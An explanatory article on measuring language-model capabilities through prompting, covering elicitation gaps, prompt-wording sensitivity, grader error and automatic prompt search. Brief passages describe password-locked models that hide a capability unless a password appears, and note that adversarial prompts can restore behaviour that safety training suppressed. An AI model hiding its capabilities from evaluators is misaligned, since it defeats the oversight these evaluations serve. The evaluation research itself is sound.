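# Natural-language prompting as a way to find out what AI models can do

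## Capabilities, prompts and the idea of questioning a model

Natural-language prompting is the practice of giving an AI model a task in ordinary words and judging the text that comes back. It is the usual way to find out what a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can do, such as add, translate, pass a bar exam or write a convincing phishing email. AI companies consult the results when they decide whether to train or release a system. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that underestimating a model's potential for harm could lead to catastrophic decisions about deployment.

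Prompting a model to find out what it can do resembles giving an oral examination. But the same model can fail a task worded one way and pass it worded another, so its score depends on the wording as well as on the model. A capability is what a model can reliably do on a class of tasks under some stated, reasonable conditions. Elicitation is any attempt to make a model show a capability it has. Prompting is one form of elicitation, and the one that takes the fewest resources.

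### From prompt to score

For the task of adding two-digit numbers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call the pair (23, 34) a query. Before a model can process the query, somebody has to choose a prompting strategy, a rule that turns the query into text such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" One query can therefore yield many different inputs.

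A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. It takes the list of tokens and returns one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token:

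$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which the experimenter sets. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities at temperature 1 would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the first token would rise to about 98 per cent.

The software then chooses a token, a step called sampling. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, while other procedures draw at random, often from the few most probable. The software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A grader then compares the answer with a success condition, in this case the number 57. A benchmark is a fixed collection of queries with an overall measure, most often the percentage of correct answers.

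Strictly speaking, only one step in this chain is the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function from tokens to logits and count everything else (tokenizer, temperature, sampling, prompt) as background conditions of the test. They admit that this line is largely a convention and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. Outside testers often cannot see the conditions in commercial systems, because the company may insert instructions before the user's first message, filter the output or call a search system in the background.

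Grading can also produce misleading results. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The apparent decline came from a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the success condition did not allow for.

### Base models, post-training, fine-tuning and scaffolds

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

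Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. A prominent technique for assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of outputs and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) lists training on selected examples of worked reasoning and rewards for answers that a program can check as typical parts of their post-training.

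Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, usually on a small set of examples or rewards. An evaluator may fine-tune a model after the developer has finished training it, to see what it can be trained to do. Harding and Sharadin argue that the result is a different model because it computes a different function.

A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a model, and it does not change the model's weights. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Because a scaffold can call the model hundreds of times, a score for "the model" on a long task often measures the model and scaffold together. Harding and Sharadin accept that a complex enough scaffold makes it reasonable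 to speak of a new model.

### What it takes to have a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" means that the prompt does not effectively supply the ability. Their example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model could then score well by looking words up.

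Under the same scheme, a capability is hidden from a party when a prompt exists that would bring it out but that party does not know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but familiar to a user who stumbled on the right phrasing.

The definition is deliberately informal and, read literally, does not distinguish a model that performs a task from one that arrives at the right answers some other way. Harding and Sharadin build their account around that problem. They start from an old idea in the philosophy of action, that a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. In their version for models, a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions under which its output succeeds, reliably across queries, whenever that output is best explained as directed at doing X.

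They use "directed at doing X" as a weaker substitute for "trying to do X", one that requires no will, intention or effort. They propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when the experimenter alters something relevant to the task and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant.

Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24 and stay the same when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". If the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57" comes before the question, the answer is still correct, but changing 23 to 24 no longer changes it, so the output was not directed at addition. If the model is instead told to give a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to give 57, a harmless rewording is likely to change the answer, so the output fails the other half of the test.

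The same test separates refusals from failures. A model that declines to add 23 and 34 will decline to add 24 and 34 in much the same words, so by this standard it has not attempted the sum. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators discard such outputs and compute the success rate on the rest. For example, if a model refused 40 questions out of 100 and got 54 of the other 60 right, its ordinary score would be 54 per cent, but its score on the questions it attempted would be 90 per cent. They also caution, correctly it seems, that the evidence becomes weaker as fewer queries remain.

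On this view, familiar techniques have different effects. A few-shot prompt, which places several solved examples before the question, works partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task instead of a different one. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps, makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly makes the model attempt harmful tasks less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that it leaves the ability in place, since modest further training or an adversarial prompt can often bring the behaviour back.

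The test's inventors list several limits. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that produce identical behaviour in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second half of the test cannot be run. Behaviour alone is never enough to determine which explanation is best, so researchers may have to look at the model's internal workings.

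If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition fits this more natural verdict, since no reasonable prompt would bring out the behaviour. Harding and Sharadin can reach the same verdict by requiring that the action be practically available to the model, which for a text generator means that the outputs carrying it out have some appreciable probability.

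### Competence and performance

Linguists studied the gap between having an ability and showing it long before anyone tested a chatbot. Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual speech. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how the verb works, but something such as a lapse of attention got in the way. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, chiefly to programs that classify images.

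His best example of failure in spite of competence comes from infants. Babies drop their toys, apparently unconcerned, and an observer might conclude that they do not expect unsupported things to fall. Psychologists then removed the need for motor control by showing infants small puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating object, showing that they did expect unsupported things to fall, even though their everyday behaviour had not revealed it.

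Critics of AI usually stress the opposite mismatch, success without competence. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay on benchmark results, describes a system that successfully classified malignant skin cancers from photographs. An important cue was a ruler in the picture, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar result for BERT, a 2018 language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell once researchers wrote examples on which those rules failed.

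Neither mismatch means that failures never count as evidence. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so a team raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the syntax. Nim failed even though he didn't need to speak, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to infer that chimpanzees really lack the capacity for syntax.

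Talk of a model's "knowledge" invites an argument about whether machines know anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this argument by redefining performance and competence. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can do well on an exam without being competent, and a well-prepared student can do badly because of panic.

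*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) offers a more technical reading. It defines a model as competent at a task to the extent that its predictions depend on the properties that determine the right answer. For example, whether an English verb should be "cross" or "crosses" depends on the number of its subject, not on an inserted phrase such as "a genus of apes". A competent model's output should therefore change when researchers alter its internal representation of number, and stay the same when they alter its representation of the inserted phrase. Davies, Jiang and Zhai tested the method on BERT and a close relative, using tasks about relations between word meanings. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the experiments are now useful mainly for showing that researchers can measure competence in this sense. The method requires access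 to the model's internals and an agreed account of what determines the right answer, which few interesting tasks have.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A little notation makes the logic of testing easier to follow. Write $s(M, e, T)$ for the score that model $M$ gets on task $T$ under elicitation method $e$. If the task consists of queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the score is the average chance of success:

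$$s(M, e, T) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(M \text{ succeeds on } q_i \text{ under } e)$$

Let $E$ be the set of methods that the evaluator permits. What people usually want to know is the best score that any permitted method would produce:

$$s^*(M, T) = \max_{e \in E} s(M, e, T)$$

No single member of a set exceeds the maximum of that set, so for any permitted method $e_0$ that somebody has actually tried,

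$$s(M, e_0, T) \le s^*(M, T).$$

A valid score is a lower bound on the best score a model can achieve. If three prompts score 40, 62 and 71 per cent, the best achievable score is at least 71 per cent, and the two lower results don't change that. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in one test and its performance under better elicitation. Nobody can determine the full size of the gap from existing scores, because the best method may be one that nobody has tried.

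The word "honest" matters in that sentence because the bound fails if the method supplies the ability, like the dictionary in the prompt, or if the model memorised the test items during training. Harding and Sharadin mention a collection of cause-and-effect questions that GPT-4 had largely memorised, so a high score on it was weak evidence of causal reasoning. Chance can also inflate a score. An observed score of 70 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so an evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the highest score will overstate the true figure unless she checks the winning prompt on fresh questions.

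One successful method is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot requires establishing that every permitted method fails. A low score under $e_0$ leaves open whether another method would succeed. The evaluator cannot try them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{94}$ prompts of just twenty tokens. This is why Greenblatt and colleagues call it difficult to show that a model does not possess a capability, and why they treat the techniques known at any one time for getting around safety training as giving only a lower bound on what people might elicit. Repeated failure under varied and competent efforts can make inability likely, as it did with Nim, but does not prove it.

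The maximum also depends on what $E$ contains. Enlarging the set can raise the maximum but never lower it. Greenblatt and colleagues define possession using prompts only. They note that this definition covers what somebody could extract through a company's ordinary interface, but leaves out abilities that a person with access to the weights could easily elicit by fine-tuning. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete without a description of $E$.

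Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of prompt. HELM, a large evaluation project, used the same prompting strategy for every model because it treats prompts as a form of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin object that identical conditions may handicap one model more than another. Suppose that model A scores 60 per cent with one prompt and 80 with another, while model B scores 70 and 72. A tester who uses only the first prompt ranks B higher, and a tester who looks for each model's best score ranks A higher. The second procedure is the right one for judging capability, so long as the prompts do not give away the answer, but the shared prompt may better predict what an ordinary user will get.

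### The interview assumption

People who treat a single reply as a measure of a model's ability tend to assume what they would assume of a cooperative human. This "interview assumption" has four parts.

1. The model understands the question as the questioner meant it. Firestone raises the possibility that a machine "misunderstands" its task, for instance which feature of an image it should report, and points out that people in experiments sometimes do the same.

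2. The model tries. A refusal breaks this condition openly. A model can also break it without any visible sign, as Greenblatt and colleagues arranged when they trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password.

3. The answer reports what the model knows. It may not, if the format leaves no room for the right report. Image classifiers have confidently labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one learns that they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a similarly restricted choice, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

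4. The ability is stable across wordings, so that one phrasing of a question stands in for the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding by Perez and colleagues from 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The questioner's self-description had no bearing on what the right answer was.

Psychologists use these as working assumptions when they study people, and they have had a long time to learn when the assumptions fail. Millière and Rathkopf see no prior reason to expect the same assumptions to hold for language models. They consider one careless use of them, concluding from a failed test alone that a model lacks an ability, a form of anthropocentric bias.

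Errors in the four parts can bias the score in different directions. A misread question or a missing attempt usually makes the score understate what the model could do, while an answer that comes from memory or a shortcut makes it overstate this. Instability across wordings can do either, depending on whether the tester happened to choose a good or bad phrasing.

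## How much the wording of a prompt changes the score

Stability across wordings is the easiest of the four parts of the interview assumption to test. An evaluator keeps the model and the questions fixed, changes the wording of the prompt and scores the answers again. Researchers have run this experiment many times since 2023, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that trivial changes sharply lower a model's score, while others found that most of the effect disappears with a better grader.

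### Formatting and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of their prompts and kept the words the same. A prompt might present a text after the label "Passage:" and leave room for a reply after "Answer:", with two vertical bars in between. Another version might put the labels in capitals or replace the bars with a new line. Multiple-choice options could have letters or Roman numerals, in round or square brackets.

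The researchers wrote a small grammar by hand to define which formats count as equivalent. Its basic unit is a label, a separator and a slot for text, and its rules combine these units into a full prompt. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and labels and differ only in capitals, spacing, separators and numbering. Further rules exclude layouts that nobody would plausibly write.

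The grammar allows far more formats than anyone can afford to test in full, so Sclar and colleagues treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each format is a machine, and its payout is the model's accuracy. Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy $\theta_i$ that format $i$ would reach on the whole dataset:

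$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

$N_i$ is the number of questions tried so far with that format, $S_i$ is the number answered correctly, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a starting guess. In each round the program draws one random value from every distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of fresh questions and updates the counts. It often picks formats that have done well. A format with few trials has a wide distribution and occasionally produces a high draw, so the search does not drop it too early. The program uses half the budget to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, this time picking the lowest draws and reusing the results already collected. The spread is the difference between the two formats' accuracies. Automatic prompt optimisation uses similar searches but keeps only the best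 prompt.

Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the largest gap between formats was 76 percentage points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The median gap was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task, and testing more formats could only have increased it. The effect persisted in larger models, with more solved examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public, a search over 320 formats found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task.

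Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so changing the format could change which model scored higher. When one format put either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B ahead by at least two points, there was about a 14 per cent chance that a different format would put the other model ahead by at least two points. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so an evaluator who ran only one of the formats would have had no sign of the problem.

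*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) extended the research on prompt layout to wording. According to the summary in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

Developers have long since replaced the models in these early experiments, and the scoring methods have also come under attack.

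### Graders that miss right answers

A grader can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose a model picks the right option on 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions. With one prompt, it replies with a letter, and a grader that looks for a letter marks all 90 answers correct. With another prompt, it makes the same choices but writes out the chosen option in words. The grader finds a letter in only 30 of the correct replies, so the score falls from 90 to 30.

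Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that errors of this kind caused much of the reported sensitivity. They tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. The first was a rigid method, which on multiple-choice benchmarks compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, without having it write a reply. The second used another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the reply matched the correct answer, given the question and both answers.

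The largest contrast came from Gemma-2, a small open Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the model judge. The ranking of models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from about 0.30 under rigid scoring to 0.92 under the model judge.

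The improvement was less complete on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. It reached 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added three commercial models, but those were presumably easy to tell apart from the small open ones under any wording.

The judge doesn't have to be a model either. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based grader used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. It produced a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the model judge. The gain seems to come from recognising right answers however they are written.

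Hua and colleagues' objection applies to the 2023 results, since Sclar and colleagues also mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models, so their findings do not show that grader error caused all of the 76-point gap. On the multiple-choice sets, they also changed more than the grader, because one method used option probabilities and the other used written replies.

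### Changing the question itself

Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around each question, the labels on the options and the request for an answer. They left the question alone. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the question as well, in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. The October 2026 revision of their paper sorts the changes into four groups:

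- word-level changes, such as typos, missing function words, extra spaces and words split or run together;
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text;
- added text, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement;
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

Some of these changes damage the prompt heavily. For example, the default typo setting gives every word an even chance of being altered. Still, a model judge checked 2,400 of the riskiest word-level changes and found only five that removed information needed for the answer. Its judgements agreed with those of human experts 94 per cent of the time.

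The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with the most damaging change in each group. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
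| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered the score by at most half a point for every model here except GPT-5, which fits what Hua and colleagues found. Dirty text lowered scores more, including those of the commercial models. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21 per cent, comes from Llama-3.1-8B with quotation-mark padding, where average accuracy fell by about half, from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent.

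The scores in GPT-5's row probably understate what the model can do. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning to save computation, and they describe the results as a lower bound on its performance under these changes. Even on the clean questions, it scored 74.0 per cent, below the 75.7 per cent of Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

Grader error may also account for some of the Brittlebench results. The software accepted an answer only if the model had placed it inside a specified tag. When the prompt included solved examples, padding with quotation marks cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 10.7 per cent, far below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. If the padding had only made the questions harder to understand, accuracy would have fallen towards 25 per cent, so the lower score suggests that many replies contained no answer the software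 could extract.

Some failures would remain even with a better method of reading the replies. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes to the prompts reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The model copied stray spaces from the prompts into its code, splitting "number" into "numbe r", so the programs did not run even though their logic was often intact. Whether this counts as a lack of ability depends on whether the stated task includes cleaning up the input.

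A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. Many of these shifts were small, since the rank correlation with the original order stayed above 0.8 for most kinds of change, but it fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and line breaks. Romanou and colleagues did not include the commercial models in this calculation.

### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

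An accuracy figure combines questions that a model always gets wrong with questions that it gets wrong only under some wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a variance decomposition. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings under which the model answers item $i$ correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these shares over all $n$ items. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and it splits exactly into two parts:

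$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording variance}}$$

Item variance is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. Wording variance is large when the model's answer to the same question changes between right and wrong as the wording changes. Brittleness is the wording variance divided by the total variance.

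Take four items and four wordings, with 1 for a correct answer:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

The average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The item variance is (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.156. The wording variance is (0 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0)/4, or about 0.094. Brittleness is therefore 0.094/0.25, or 0.375.

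Yet every wording gives the same score, so the standard deviation of scores across templates, which Hua and colleagues measured, is zero in this example and the model counts as perfectly stable. Romanou and colleagues' measure attributes more than a third of the variation to wording. Both results are correct, because item B's loss under the fourth wording cancels item C's gain in the overall score.

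Hua and colleagues' own data contain the same pattern. They had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, where the answers came from Gemma-2, only 52 per cent of the questions got the same verdict under every template, compared with 86 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 73 per cent over all six benchmarks. A model of Gemma-2's size probably guesses often on GPQA, and a small difference in wording can easily change a guess.

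One template may be better than another on every example, or it may help on some examples and hurt on others, in which case the effects can cancel out in the average score. Sadrieh measured this cancellation directly in a thesis and found that the interaction between template and example made up 54 per cent of per-example variability on average. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every example, so an evaluator who looks for the one good template will miss much of the effect of wording.

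By Romanou and colleagues' measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Harsher changes to the prompts would raise these shares even if the models stayed the same. The shares are also upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and separating the effect of wording from chance requires repeated runs of the same prompt. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would give different answers to different wordings, and with many wordings its brittleness would come out close to 1, although wording had no influence on it.

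Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on GPQA and on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models have reached similar scores on these tests. For GPQA, guessing on hard questions seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Best and worst cases, item by item

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) removed two of these sources of doubt. They ran their models at temperature 0, which takes away the randomness of sampling, and used a model judge that accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. One model wrote rewordings of each problem, and another discarded any that changed the answer, leaving about 20 per problem. Thakur and colleagues then counted how many problems the tested model solved under every wording, how many under the original wording, and how many under at least one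 wording.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 94.8 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K in their original wording. It solved 38.0 per cent under every wording tested and 99.0 per cent under at least one. On a set of harder maths problems, the three figures were 61.8, 16.2 and 93.6 per cent. Wording can therefore change whether the model solves a particular problem, even with a flexible grader and no sampling noise.

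The worst-case and best-case figures are easy to misread because no single prompt produced either. A model with an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each of 21 wordings would score about 95 per cent under any one of them, but would get all 21 right only 34 per cent of the time. Lucky guesses can inflate the best-case figure, since someone guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 21 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-20B's best case of 97.0 per cent on MMLU is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

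The best-case figure also differs from the best achievable score, $s^*$, which requires one method for the whole task. Write $s_i(e)$ for the chance of success on item $i$ under wording $e$. Picking the best wording separately for each item can only give a higher number:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_e s_i(e) \;\ge\; \max_e \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i(e)$$

In the four-item example, the left side is 75 per cent and the right side is 50 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, the evaluator would have to know in advance that item C needs the fourth wording, and that usually requires knowing the answer.

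Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 95 per cent can lose 95 points but gain only 5. With different helper models doing the writing, checking and grading, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9 to as low as 34.0 per cent, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

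Nobody compared the helpers' verdicts with human judgement. In one printed example, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, correctly adds up the thickness of four books in several wordings, but replies that it lacks information when the problem becomes a string of questions. The paper prints only part of that version, and that part contains none of the measurements, so the reply may have been justified.

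Wording affects scores more on some tasks than on others. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, then used a model judge to score all 132,000 replies from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score had a smaller spread, and the relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, which overstates a correlation. Scores near the top of a fixed scale have little room to vary, and some of the variants added ambiguity or unrelated text, so they may have changed the task. The finding is still useful in practice, because a model's sensitivity to wording will mostly show up on tasks that it does only moderately well.

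### Judges and reasoning models

Replacing a rigid grader with a model judge adds a second prompt, which instructs the judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how much judges depend on the wording of this prompt, such as whether it opens with "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge". The risk that this wording affected the results was probably small in Hua and colleagues' study, because their judge only had to compare a reply with a known answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results.

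Judging without a reference answer is harder. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, asked models that take images and text to rate, from 1 to 5, how far the robot in a recording had got with its task. They paraphrased only the task description. In one case, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" led to ratings at opposite ends of the scale for the same recording.

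Jeung and colleagues counted how often the same recording received both a failing rating (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5) across paraphrases of the prompt. For GPT-5.1, this happened with 15 per cent of recordings when the paraphrases swapped in synonyms, 20 per cent when they rearranged the sentence, and 30 per cent when they switched between describing the action and describing the result. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were lower, at 5, 14 and 16 per cent respectively. The output is a single number, so a grader's failure to recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words cannot explain these reversals.

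Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording, as it should if they first work out what the question means. When Jeung and colleagues had models rate robot videos, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent but made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL less consistent. Larger models within a family also tended to contradict themselves more often. These results may not carry over to exam questions, which are a very different task.

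Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on text questions with three kinds of word-level damage. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without written reasoning and by 2.38 points with it, so reasoning removed about a seventh of the loss. This analysis left out questions for which the software could not extract an answer, and the loss was smaller than in the main comparison. That again hints at grader error, although the two analyses cover somewhat different changes. None of these studies tested the flagship models released since the summer of 2026, so they don't show whether the newest reasoning models are less sensitive to wording.

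The number of wordings an evaluator needs depends on the claim. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same variance and ranking figures from 12 templates as from more than 100. Jeung and colleagues found that contradictions became more common as they added paraphrases, but levelled off after about seven. A dozen wordings and a competent grader are probably enough for an average score, but they cannot establish that a model is unable to answer a particular question. If a model fails under 12 wordings chosen at random, it could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, succeed under as many as 22 per cent of all wordings.

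## Searching for better prompts by machine

A dozen random wordings leave almost every possible prompt untried, and good prompts may be rare. An evaluator who wants a model's best score, and not its average over wordings, can have a program look for a better prompt. The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score each one on a development set, a collection of questions with known answers.
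3. Keep the best candidates, vary them and score the new versions, until the budget runs out.
4. Test the winner once on held-out questions that played no part in the search.

The modern versions, in which a language model writes the candidate prompts, go back to APE (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) and OPRO (Yang and colleagues, 2024).

### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives the model that writes the prompts much more than a score to work with. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on systems that call a language model several times. One of these systems answers questions that need more than one document. It searches using the question, summarises the results and has the model write a second search query. The starting prompt for that last step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

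GEPA splits the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it takes a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a small batch of feedback questions. It records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the grader, such as an error message from a compiler. GEPA gives this record to a language model, which rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong. It then runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless it scores higher than the old one. It scores each surviving prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

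"Pareto" refers to GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to vary. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves only 1 and 2. A search that always varied the best prompt would use A every time. GEPA drops C, because A solves every question C solves, but keeps B, the only prompt that solves question 4. It then picks A or B at random, with odds of three to two, because A is best or joint best on three questions and B on two. On four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always varying the best prompt. That fits Sadrieh's finding that one template is rarely best for every example.

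The finished prompt for the second search query is a page long. It contains instructions not to paraphrase the original question and to look for information missing from the first document, along with examples from the task.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model's weights using only the scores of its attempts. GRPO had 24,000 trial runs per task. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

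| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
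| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA raised the average by 9.6 points and GRPO by 3.7. GEPA's developers ran this comparison themselves, and they note that other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of runs, so 24,000 may have been too few. The table shows that prompt search can improve results more when runs are limited, but not that prompts can achieve more than changes to the weights.

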